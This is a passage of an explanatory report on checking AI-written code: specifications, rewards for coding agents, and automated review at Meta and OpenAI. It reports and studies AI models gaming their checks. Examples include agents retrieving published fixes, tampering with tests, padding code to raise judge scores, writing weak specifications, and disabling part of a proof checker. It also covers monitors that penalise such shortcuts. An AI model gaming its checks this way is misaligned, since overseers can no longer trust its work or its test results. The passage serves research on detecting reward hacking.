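|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
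| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

About a quarter of the Codex specifications that accepted all the correct examples also accepted an incorrect one. A developer who tried only correct examples would have missed these errors. Even the figures in the last column may be too high, because a specification can pass every example tried and still be wrong on an untested one.

Writing the specification was often harder for Codex than writing the program. Agarwal and colleagues found that, of 187 problems where its specification was wrong and each input had a single correct answer, Codex solved 153 in Python. Codex was also unreliable at checking its own specifications, approving 49 of 191 that the examples had shown to be wrong.

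Yang and colleagues reported much lower scores on the short HumanEval problems, from 28% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview down to 1% for DeepSeek-V3.1. But their method required a model to prove that a specification accepted each correct example. When they tried this on specifications written by human experts, the best model could prove all the examples for only 50 of 164 problems. The low scores are therefore probably due more to the difficulty of the proofs than to bad specifications, and Yang and colleagues treat a failed proof as inconclusive for this reason.

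Partial specifications can still be useful. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes an experiment in which models wrote postconditions for Java projects with known bugs. The postconditions caught one bug in eight, including some that an established tool had missed.

### Whether people can check specifications more easily than code

A model that writes both the program and the specification can make the task easier by specifying less. If training rewards it whenever verification succeeds, it can specify only that a sorting program's output must be in order, then write a program that always returns an empty list. A company could have people approve the specifications first, but then training would favour weak specifications that look complete to reviewers.

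There is little direct evidence on whether people find more mistakes in specifications than in code. In the study by Kaufman and Murali described earlier, experienced programmers judged incorrect assertions with only 49% accuracy. Those assertions were Python postconditions, which are short logical statements, written in a familiar language, so brevity alone does not make a specification easy to check.

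In *SpecSyn* (2026), programmers rated the system's specifications about as clear and accurate as the reference ones. These ratings show approval, but the study did not measure whether the programmers could spot a wrong specification.

A more careful review gave better results. For *AuXSpec* (2026), one of the researchers with Lean experience compared 300 reference problems with their descriptions, without help from a model. The reviewer had to support each reported error with a test case that exposed it and a corrected version. The review found errors in 21 problems and a proof exposed one more, bringing the total to 22 (7.3%). Some of the errors were in the example programs, not the specifications. An expert can evidently find such mistakes, but nobody knows how many the reviewer missed, and few companies could review every specification this carefully.

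*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) describes a small online-banking system written by AI. The author reviewed the specifications but never read the code line by line. One rule, a conservation law for the bank's money, stayed the same when the system grew from one-time to scheduled payments, although the code grew substantially. But when specifications were longer than a few pages, the AI sometimes dropped parts of them without saying so. The code appeared correct, though the author judged this from simulated runs. The conservation law also can't detect payments sent to the wrong account, because the total amount of money doesn't change.

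A specification saves a reviewer more work when it is short compared with the code and rarely changes. The two conditions for sorting apply to every sorting program, so a reviewer who has checked them once can accept the output of any program verified against them. A payroll program with 3,000 pay rates needs a specification that lists them all, and someone has to check it again whenever the rates change.

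## Rewarding coding agents with tests, rubrics, users and evaluator agents at Qwen

Few programming tasks come with a formal specification, so companies that train coding agents need another way to score the agents' work. The agents produce too much for experts to read it all. While training its Beam model, the AI company Reflection generated more than 100 million attempts at coding and other tasks in four weeks, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection, 2026).

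In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), which describes four replacements for the expert: tests, rubrics (lists of criteria that a judge model scores), users' replies, and agents that evaluate whole programs. The team used each for a different kind of task, so its results don't show which works best.

### Scalable, faithful and robust

The Qwen team judges rewards by three criteria. A reward is scalable if a developer can produce it cheaply for every attempt in a training run. It is faithful if it reflects what the user wanted. It is robust if it stays faithful on unusual programs and while a model is learning to score well on it. The team argues that most existing methods meet only two of the three.

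| Method | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | No, they cover a thin layer of intent | Relatively |
| Judge models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert review | No | Yes | Yes |

These ratings are the team's opinions, not measurements, and two of them look generous. The paid developers described earlier mostly saw no difference in security between a vulnerable program and a repaired one, so expert review is not always faithful. The team's own training runs also show models exploiting tests on a large scale.

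### Checking the tasks before training on them

For bug fixes and small features, the Qwen team rewards an agent for passing tests. It builds the tasks automatically from GitHub pull requests, much as SWE-bench did, and keeps a task only if its tests fail on the old code and pass after the human fix.

That doesn't guarantee that the tests match the instruction. In one task, the whole instruction was "do-while loop", but the tests also required operators it didn't mention. In another, a package failed to import when an optional library was missing, but the tests checked unrelated plasma physics calculations, so fixing the import didn't affect the reward.

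The team therefore built a judge agent that explores each task's code, runs commands, and assesses whether the instruction is clear enough for someone to attempt the task and whether the tests match the instruction. The team compared the agent's answers with human labels.

| Version of the judge | Clear instruction: precision | Recall | Matching tests: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, three votes | 97.3% | 92.2% | 74.0% | 78.7% |
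| Qwen-Max, three votes | 95.5% | 92.2% | 73.5% | 76.6% |
| Qwen-Max with examples | 100% | 85.7% | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen-Max with examples and the human fix | 100% | 83.1% | 75.9% | 87.2% |

Going by the label names, precision here is the share of approved tasks that people also considered sound, and recall is the share of sound tasks that the judge approved. The judge recognised clear instructions well but was less reliable about tests. Even the most precise version would leave mismatched tests in about one in five of the tasks it approved.

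A model trained on the filtered tasks still did better on two benchmarks than one trained without the filter, and about as well on SWE-bench Verified. The team also found that tasks a Qwen model had never solved were much more likely to be faulty, so a developer who picks the hardest tasks for training may be picking faulty ones.

### Penalising shortcuts

Agents can cheat even on well-made tasks. The tests check only the final code, so an agent can earn the reward by finding the published fix or by interfering with the tests. The Qwen team had removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off the internet for tasks that didn't need it, but agents still retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of attempts. Of those attempts, 72% passed, compared with 60% of all attempts, so training on the tests alone would tend to encourage agents to look for existing solutions.

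The team then added a monitor that checked everything an agent did, including its commands and the pages it opened. If the agent used a shortcut on the monitor's list, training reduced its reward. A reviewing agent regularly searched new attempts for shortcuts missing from the list, and the team added the ones that kept recurring.

| Average over three SWE-bench benchmarks | Trained without the monitor | Trained with it |
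|---|---|---|
| Attempts that used a listed shortcut | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed the tests with a shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without one | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests either way | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The last row is the sum of the two above it. A company that looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the model trained without the monitor.

Clean successes rose from 40.22% to 60.53% with the monitor because agents took fewer shortcuts. The rise does not show that the model became better at fixing bugs, since among attempts with no listed shortcut, about 65% passed without the monitor and 61% with it. This comparison is rough, because the unmonitored model may have cheated mainly on hard tasks, which would mean its clean attempts were on easier ones.

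The same monitor penalised shortcuts during training and counted them afterwards, so any shortcut it could not recognise would count as a clean success. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a judge model was very good at detecting clear cases of reward hacking, but they tested existing models, which had not been trained against that judge.

Reflection's design for Beam allows an independent check. A judge examined patches that had passed their tests and withheld the correctness reward from any it flagged as hacked. Reflection also monitored the model's written reasoning for signs that it intended to cheat, but did not feed the results directly into the reward. Training therefore put less pressure on the model to hide cheating from this monitor than from the judge.

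### What weak tests let through

A monitor that looks for shortcuts may miss an agent that writes a wrong program without taking any. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often tests accept wrong programs. For 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Rajan asked a model to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the human fix on up to 12 inputs to see whether they behaved differently.

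| Model writing the patches | Tasks with a passing patch that behaved differently | Tasks where it differed on a case in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the human fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is a stricter measure, because a patch can differ from the human fix on some unusual input and still be a valid solution. The first version of the audit, in June 2026, reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4. Rajan lowered the figure after finding that on three tasks the supposedly wrong patches were the human fix itself. The tasks come from only two projects, so the rates may not hold for the whole benchmark.

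These rates show what would pass the tests if a model were trying to cheat. Rajan also checked what had passed in practice, using public training data made up of attempts whose patches had passed the tests. In the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent, 19.4% of 873 attempts behaved differently from the reference fix on a case described in the issue. A model that reviewed these differences judged 6.9% of the attempts to be wrong, and further model reviews gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. The rate was 5.4% in a second dataset and 2.3% in a third, from NVIDIA. No person labelled any of these cases. One of the fixes judged wrong sent a website's cookie to every subdomain even when the setting meant to prevent this was on.

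Adding another test can repair many of the faulty tests. A fuller search of the SWE-agent-LM data found 324 wrong fixes, and for 290 of them Rajan now has a test that the reference fix passes and the wrong fix fails. All nine wrong fixes in the NVIDIA sample also have such a test.

Running these tests on both fixes was essential. In an earlier trial, 62% of the model-written tests that gave a clear result failed on the correct fix. A judge model that only read the tests classed seven of eight vulnerable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

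Rajan does not claim that such errors harm training. In Zhang's experiment with short Python problems, weak and strong tests produced almost equally good models. Stronger tests may matter more on tasks like these, where a patch must fit into a large project. Rajan cites Arctic-SWE, a 2026 project that strengthened the tests in three collections of such tasks and reported training gains.

### Judges that read a web page and judges that use it

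Tests can't easily check whether a web page looks right. The Qwen team gave a judge model each page's source code, screenshots and a checklist averaging 26 items, and the model scored each item from 0 to 10. Checklists also helped human raters agree with each other, partly by making them less likely to prefer attractive pages that didn't work.

The judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 or 0.90 depending on the model used as judge. But on individual pairs of pages, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. This disagreement matters more for reinforcement learning, which rewards single attempts, than for ranking models over hundreds of tasks.

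Training against judges of this kind also produced reward hacking. The models wrote more and more styling and script code, which raised their scores without improving the pages. This was probably because the judge couldn't press a button to see what happened. It had instructions to verify such behaviour from the code, and longer code may have looked like a more complete feature.

The team's alternative was a judge that uses the page. A planning model first writes a list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A browser carries them out and records the result, and the judge scores the recording. Planning all the actions in advance is more efficient than choosing each one after seeing the result of the last. With this reward, code length stayed stable and the trained model scored higher on test tasks than with either of two judges that didn't use the page.

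The team says the new judge resists padding because it bases the reward on what the page does. That is probably most of the explanation, but the judge also received the source code with the recording, so long code could still have influenced it. The judge also sees only the listed actions being tried, so if the planner never submits an empty form, a crash on one doesn't lower the page's reward.

The team also used this judge to select the best of four attempts at each task, then trained an unfinished Qwen model on the selected pages. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The team didn't compare this with training on randomly selected pages, so some of the gain may have come from the extra training rather than the judge's selection.

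### Learning from users' replies

For everyday programming work, the Qwen team uses users' replies to judge what the assistant did. It collected 125,528 conversations between a coding assistant and senior engineers at the company. A Qwen model then labelled each of the engineers' replies as positive, negative or neutral about what the assistant had just done. "I don't see the delete button on the page", for example, counted as negative. The model had to cite words from the reply as evidence and choose neutral when in doubt.

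After the opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied users rarely say so. They usually just ask for the next thing, but so do users who haven't noticed a fault.

The simplest way to train on these conversations is to imitate all of the assistant's responses. The team compared this with a method it calls Span-KTO, which also imitates the responses that drew neutral replies but treats the others differently. For each of those responses it calculates

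r = log(probability under the model in training / probability under the starting model).

Training raises r for responses that users approved and lowers it for those they rejected. For example, if a rejected response becomes half as likely as it was at the start of training, its r falls from 0 to about −0.69.

| Benchmark | Imitating every response | Span-KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Aone-bench, private to Alibaba | 14.8% | 28.1% |
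| SWE-bench Verified | 54.2% | 59.8% |
| OctoBench, on following instructions | 62.3% | 67.4% |

The 13.3-point gain on Aone-bench is measured against a model trained to imitate the same conversations, including the bad responses, not against the model before training. Both models learned from the same engineers, so familiarity with Alibaba's code does not by itself explain the difference.

Leaving out bad examples also doesn't fully explain why Span-KTO helped. When the team trained the model to imitate the conversations but ignored the rejected responses, the average score on three SWE-bench benchmarks fell from 41.8% to 37.2%. Rejected responses evidently contain a lot of useful work. The team reported the best checkpoint (saved version) of each model, which may exaggerate the gains somewhat.

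The team chose not to train a reward model on the replies, arguing that a stronger coding model would learn to exploit it, but didn't test this. Its own method also relies on a model to interpret what users meant. Because the method used a fixed set of old conversations, the coding model couldn't try new ways of pleasing users and be rewarded for them, as GPT-4o in effect did before the update that flattered people. Several rounds of training, each using replies to the latest model, would better test whether the signal is robust.

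### Agents that evaluate whole projects

In the longest tasks, an agent writes a complete project from a description. Projects can meet the same description in very different ways, so it's hard to write tests in advance. The Qwen team instead used an evaluator agent, which turns the description into a checklist, tries out the code and gives an overall score.

Early versions of the evaluator often read the code without running it. Some repaired the project before grading it, or excused failed tests. The team revised the instructions and compared the evaluator's choices with the results of each original project's tests. When choosing among up to four attempts at the same task, the evaluator picked the best one 58% of the time with the first revision and 67% with the fourth. A fifth revision, with many more rules, lowered this to 60%.

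To see whether the scores were useful for training, the team had a strong Qwen model write projects, kept 19,050 attempts that met basic requirements, and had the same model evaluate them. The team trained a weaker model, Qwen 3.6 Turbo, on the attempts that scored at least 8, roughly half of the total. For comparison, it trained one copy on an equally large random sample and another on all the attempts. The weaker model scored 11.4 before training. It had no internet access during testing, so it couldn't download a solution.

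| Training data | Attempts | 150 steps | 300 steps | About 450 steps | 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 9,139 | 20.3 | 21.2 | 21.6 | |
| Approved by the evaluator | 9,139 | 19.6 | 22.4 | 23.5 | |
| Everything | 19,050 | 20.8 | 23.1 | 21.2 | 24.8 |

Most of the improvement came from learning from the stronger model, even with randomly chosen examples, which added about 10 points. Choosing the examples with the evaluator added 1.9 more. Using all of them did better still but took more training.

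The random sample is a good control because it rules out the amount of data as an explanation, but the 1.9 points could be noise. The model trained on everything lost 2 points between two checkpoints and then gained 3.6, and the evaluator's selection scored lower than the random sample at the first checkpoint. The selected projects may also have been easier, which a random sample would not control for.

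### Does every fixed reward stop working?

*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models become more capable, so developers must keep improving their rewards along with their models. Its experiments show only that two fixed rewards went wrong and that different ones worked better. When the team trained a model on tests alone, clean successes fell sharply late in training, though the pass rate could stay high. The judges that didn't use the web pages came to reward padding.

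The experiments don't show that the better rewards will eventually fail too, or that updating them kept them working. The team added to its list of shortcuts throughout training and did not compare this with using a fixed list. Reflection also updated its judge's rubrics as Beam discovered new hacks, which is evidence that new hacks appear, but not of how much damage keeping the old rubrics would have done. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with a frozen monitor and one with an updated monitor, then examine both models with a third monitor not used in training.

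The team relies mostly on Goodhart's law for the general claim, and calls reward hacking an "inevitable consequence of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective". But the law does not determine how bad reward hacking gets, and longer training did not make it worse in Zhang's experiment. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which rules out a perfect check for all programs but does not rule out a reliable check for a particular task.

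Some fixed checks could in principle keep working as models become more capable. If a sorting program must come with a proof that it meets the two conditions given earlier, a more capable model still can't prove something false. But the developer has to protect the proof checker. In one task outside SWE-bench, a model in Rajan's audit got a proof accepted by disabling part of the checking.

A fixed reward can also stop being useful even when the model doesn't cheat. Once a model passes every test on every attempt, all its attempts earn the same reward, so it can't learn anything more from them. The team's advice is clearly right in this case, although harder tasks may be enough to fix the problem.

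Rajan provides the best evidence for the general claim. The tests for the 49 tasks stayed the same, but the share of tasks with a wrong patch that passed rose from 22.4% to 57.8% when a stronger model wrote the patches. Those models had instructions to cheat and could see part of the human fix. Wrong patches that pass appear to be much rarer in ordinary use. Among 1,344 passing patches by five leading models on another benchmark, DeepSWE, Rajan confirmed only 12 as wrong, though there were probably others.

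Cheating rates also differ greatly between current models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes a test for reward hacking by agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists rates across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
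| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The rates depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time and Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Opus 5.5 cheated far less than Grok on both tests, but a company couldn't use either test's rates to predict how often an agent would cheat on the company's code.

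Some of the most capable models cheat least, so greater ability doesn't have to bring more cheating. But in earlier tests for the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the models tuned most heavily for reasoning took shortcuts most reliably. The newer results don't refute the Qwen team, because OpenAI and Anthropic may have reached their low rates by following its recommendation to repair rewards as new hacks appear.

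## Automatic code review at Meta and OpenAI

Rewards affect what coding agents write, but companies still have to decide which changes to merge. Meta and OpenAI both produce more changes than their engineers can read closely, so they use models as reviewers. Meta lets its system merge some changes without human review, while OpenAI's reviewer mainly writes comments for developers to act on.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that lines of code per change merged by a human rose 105.9% in a year. Changes per developer rose 51%, and Meta attributes more than 80% of that increase to AI agents. Multiplying the two figures suggests that each developer now produces about three times as much code. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

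### From eligibility rules to an automatic merge

Meta's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), runs four kinds of checks on most changes. A change that fails any of them goes to a person.

The first check is whether a change is eligible, and the rules depend on who or what wrote it. For example, Meta's coding agent RACER follows runbooks, which are prepared instructions for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents (failures in live products) in the past 60 days and people rarely reverted or rejected them. Meta also limits how many changes each runbook can merge in a day.

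Next, a machine-learning model called the Diff Risk Score estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. A threshold of P20 lets through only the 20% of changes with the lowest scores. The usual threshold is P50 for runbooks with a good record, P20 for other AI sources and P5 for human authors. Organisations within Meta can set their own thresholds, and one organisation effectively skips the score for automated changes.

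A language model then reads the code and looks for safe kinds of change, such as formatting, adding logging and removing unused code, and for warning signs, such as bugs, security problems and major restructuring. It accepts a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and it finds no warning signs. Finally, the change must pass automatic checks such as tests.

An approved change from an agent merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. Human authors can merge an approved change immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it. For fixed scripts that make the same mechanical edit in many places, Meta has people review the script once, and its changes then skip both the risk score and the model's review.

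Meta always sends open-source code, code covered by the US financial-reporting law SOX, and anything that requires additional reviews to human reviewers. It also blocks runbooks that have caused incidents and those with words such as "test" in their names. The last rule is sensible because an agent that weakened a test could make later faults easier to merge.

### Why RADAR's changes cause fewer incidents

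RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes at Meta and merged 331,720. RADAR-reviewed changes are reverted a third as often as other changes and cause production incidents a fiftieth as often.

RADAR handles the changes that Meta already considers least risky, so those ratios do not show that automatic review is better than human review. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes cause the remaining 40% of incidents, so flagged changes would cause incidents 13.5 times as often as the rest even if both groups received the same review. RADAR usually sets a stricter threshold and adds several other filters, so selection could explain much of the fiftyfold difference.

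The eligibility rules also remove runbooks that cause an incident, but the comparison group still includes new changes from human teams that have caused one.

The ratios also depend on which changes Meta counts. It calculates RADAR's rates from all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it did not merge. Some of those may never have entered the codebase, so nobody could have reverted them. If none of them entered the codebase, and the comparison rate covers only merged changes, RADAR's revert rate per merged change would be about 54% of the rate for other changes, rather than a third.

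The most direct evidence about human review is in a footnote. Domain experts examined the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. But the paper doesn't give the number of incidents, and the experts already knew what had gone wrong.

Meta could test this directly by taking changes that pass all of RADAR's checks and sending a random half to human reviewers as well. Such changes rarely cause incidents, so the test would need a very large number of them, but RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day.

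### Relaxing the threshold from P25 to P50

Meta relaxed RADAR's risk threshold from P25 to P50 during the rollout. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR then approved 60.31% of eligible changes and conclude that the new threshold allowed more automation without making it less safe.

The published figures don't support the claim about safety. The paper gives no approval, revert or incident rates from before Meta's change, and its revert and incident ratios cover all 535,000 reviewed code changes. A good record among the earlier code changes could therefore hide a worse one among those newly admitted. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta may have altered other rules and models at around the same time, and that it did not assign code changes to RADAR at random.

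They also report that the median review took 35% less time for RADAR's changes than for changes reviewed by people, and that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%". A reduction can't exceed 100%, so the second figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took three or four times as long. A large reduction is plausible, since RADAR's changes don't have to wait for a person to review them.

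Adams and colleagues note that counting incidents and reverts also misses some kinds of harm. A team may fix a fault without declaring an incident, and neither measure shows how hard the code will be to maintain. But Meta mainly needs to know whether the changes it merges without human review rarely cause serious trouble, and its record on that is encouraging.

### When a comment is worth making

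OpenAI's reviewer is part of Codex, its coding system. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day, as well as every pull request inside the company. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose missing a bug would waste an hour, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If the comment is correct with probability p, its expected value in minutes is 60p − 5 − 10(1 − p), or 70p − 15. The comment is therefore worth making if p is above about 21%. If missing the bug would waste ten hours, p only has to be above about 2.5%. A comment about a typo that saves one minute isn't worth making even if it is certainly correct.

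OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. For example, if a reviewer finds 60% of bugs but developers ignore half its comments, they fix 30% of the bugs. If it finds only 45% but developers act on 90% of its comments, they fix about 40%.

This is a good reason to value precision, but it could also lead a company to value it too much. Developers notice and complain about false alarms, but they may never learn about a bug that the reviewer missed.

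Some improvements raise both precision and recall. OpenAI found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could explore the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the proposed change.

Written rules also help with faults that depend on local knowledge. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives the example of renaming a notification that another OpenAI product listens for. The code still compiles, but the other product stops receiving the notification. In OpenAI's tests, which it designed around rules people had already written, the reviewer found 98% of such problems when the repository contained relevant rules and 58.3% when it did not.

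### Separate checkers for training and for people

OpenAI also uses automatic checks while training Codex to write code, but it keeps them separate from the reviewer that developers see. A training check can be over-sensitive because nobody has to read its false alarms. It can also use extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to guess what the developer wanted. The deployed reviewer often has only an incomplete description of the task and must infer the project's conventions.

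False alarms are still a problem in training, because a model may learn to avoid writing correct code that a check penalises. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model optimised too strongly to satisfy its checker may start producing overly cautious or stylised work.

The coding model is under less pressure to learn a reviewer's weaknesses when the reviewer is kept out of the reward, like Reflection's separate monitor. This protection is limited because Codex uses the same underlying model to write and review code, so the reviewer may overlook the same faults as the writer.

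### Measuring the reviewer by developers' reactions

The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex's cloud version writes entirely by itself. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. More than 80% of developers' reactions to comments are positive.

Developers now judge the reviewer's comments as well as the code, and these figures use their approval as a proxy for the quality of the comments. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers hired by OpenAI struggled to judge comments on code they did not maintain. She had sometimes thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour's work that it was right.

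Trębacz said developers' reactions could also be used as training data, but warned that relying on them could favour what OpenAI can measure over what matters. A reviewer trained on these reactions, like a critic trained on ratings, might favour comments that people readily accept over harder ones about serious bugs.

Data from open-source projects show that acceptance rates can be misleading. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers and counted a comment as resolved if somebody marked its discussion as resolved.

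| Reviewer | Comments resolved | Share of resolved comments about functional defects |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 72.9% | 18% |
| Cursor | 67.2% | 88% |
| Codex | 54.8% | 89% |

Copilot had the highest acceptance rate, but many of its resolved comments were about documentation or alternative ways to write the code. Codex's comments may be more valuable even though developers resolved fewer of them. The strongest predictor of whether developers would act on a comment was whether it included a ready-made code suggestion, which makes a comment easier to accept whether or not the problem is important. Developers also accepted some feedback without resolving the comment, as in 114 of 470 sampled unresolved discussions in which they had replied.

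A developer can change code in response to a review comment without fixing the problem. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, describes a function that should reject zero and negative quantities. A developer responds to a comment about −3 by rejecting negative numbers, but the function still accepts zero. Alenezi also tested a rule that treats a comment as resolved once the lines it refers to have changed. In artificial histories of small programs, the rule marked the comment as resolved in 72.9% of cases where the problem remained. The rate in real projects could be very different.

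Anthropic's figures for its own reviewer have a similar weakness. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 54% of the company's pull requests now get substantive review comments, up from 16%, and that engineers mark fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. That low rate is reassuring only if engineers check the findings and mark the incorrect ones. Anthropic leaves the decision to approve a pull request to people.

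### Over-reliance and the evidence that oversight has held

Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee that code is safe. In the talk, Trębacz said people were already starting to rely on the reviewer this way, though she did not think many problems were getting through yet.

OpenAI's evidence that oversight still works is indirect. The company says that the reviewer is still about as effective on Codex's pull requests as on human-written ones, and that fewer merged pull requests need bug fixes later.

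The 46% and 53% figures cover only comments the reviewer made. If Codex learned to write faults its reviewer missed, those faults would produce no comments, so the 46% might not change. The share of pull requests with comments might fall, but it would also fall if Codex wrote better code. The decline in later bug fixes is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the reviewer noticed. However, OpenAI gives no figures for it, and better coding models could have caused the same decline.

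OpenAI also tested the reviewer on problems that an earlier version had found and people had confirmed. Even with little computation, it caught a large share of the serious ones. But when OpenAI reduced the computation, recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on human-written code. Codex's mistakes may be harder for the same model to recognise, or the problems in its code may have been more difficult to find in this test. Because a model had already found every problem in the test, the test can't measure how many problems all versions of the reviewer miss.

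### Finding bugs that human reviewers missed

A better test uses bugs that were found without the model's help. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, created 1,000 such tests from the histories of 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and the other half were reported and fixed afterwards. The model reviewed each original change without being told that it contained a bug, and passed if the bug was among its five most serious findings.

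The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those they had found only later. Its overall score was 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier.

The 64.2% is strong evidence that models can add to human review, since people had merged all of those changes with the bugs in them. The lower score on this group suggests that bugs that people miss tend to be harder for models, but the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how clearly people described the bugs.

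Scores dropped by as much as 25.5% on a separate set of 800 tests from private repositories at one large company. More of the bugs in this set required knowledge of the wider project. The models could not have seen this code in training, but they may have seen some of the open-source fixes.

The benchmark measures recall but not precision, so a model can succeed even if its other four findings are false alarms. The reviewers rarely ran the code, and some trusted misleading comments or descriptions. Instructions that encouraged models to explore the project improved scores by up to 5.8% and raised costs by about 10%. Using several agents improved scores by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much.

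### Models that review their own code

Other companies' tools also review their own work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identified 248,641 pull requests that an AI agent had written and an AI had reviewed. Of these, Copilot reviewed 95.7% of the ones it had written, Codex 54.1% and Claude Code 0.5%. A product can use several models, so these figures don't measure how often a model reviewed its own code.

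Models are more lenient towards their own code if they review it in the conversation where they wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues had models write fixes for real software issues and then rate them. In a new conversation, a working fix got a higher rating than a failing one 99% of the time. In the original conversation, that fell to between 89% and 92%, mainly because the models rated failing fixes more highly. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference. The experiments used short, simple exchanges, so the effect could be larger or smaller in long programming sessions, but starting a new conversation is an easy precaution.

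However, a new conversation doesn't give the model any new knowledge. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a different model makes a better reviewer. For each of 116 programming-contest problems, the reviewer either kept the program or rewrote it, without running any code. The table shows how many of the final programs passed all the tests.

| Model that wrote the program | No review | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 |
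|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own programs considerably, so a model can usefully review its own work. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed the stronger model's programs, it repaired 3 and broke 13. The reviewer's skill at the task seems to have mattered more here than whether a different model had written the program. The reviewer was also able to break programs because it could rewrite them, whereas a developer could have ignored a mistaken comment.

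Review may catch more faults when it is done by both the model that wrote the material and a different model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by each model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. The mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from greater skill rather than independence. Song excluded one set of reviews because an audit could not confirm that they were unedited model output.

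One team at OpenAI has made human review optional. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product with about a million lines of code, all written by Codex. Codex reviews each of its changes, asks other agents to review it too, and revises it until every reviewer approves. This resembles the retry loop described earlier, except that Codex revises its work in response to comments instead of starting over.

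Even with agents approving the code, the team initially spent every Friday cleaning up poor code. The engineers then wrote down principles for good code and had Codex look for violations and fix them. Hundreds of people within OpenAI have used the product, but Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how well the structure of a codebase written entirely by agents will hold up over several years.

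## How much reviewing would be enough

A company may review code to have a person read every change, to catch all but a small share of the faults, or to get evidence that serious faults are rare in the code it merges. The calculations below combine measured figures with simplifying assumptions, so they show the scale of the work rather than an exact number of staff.

### Reading every change

The growth figures from Meta given earlier imply that each developer now produces about 3.1 times as many lines as a year before, if all changes have grown as much as those merged by a human. If the number of developers and their reading speed stay the same, reading all of them would take 3.1 times as many hours. Developers at Microsoft spent an average of six hours a week on reviews in 2015, and growth like Meta's would raise that to nearly 19.

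Reading speed could change in either direction. Reviewers do worse on large changes, so they may need longer per line, but some AI-written changes repeat one simple edit and take little thought. People also spend time revising the AI's changes. Adams and colleagues report that Meta's agent RACER was merging about 3,000 changes a week and that 59% of its changes needed no human revisions.

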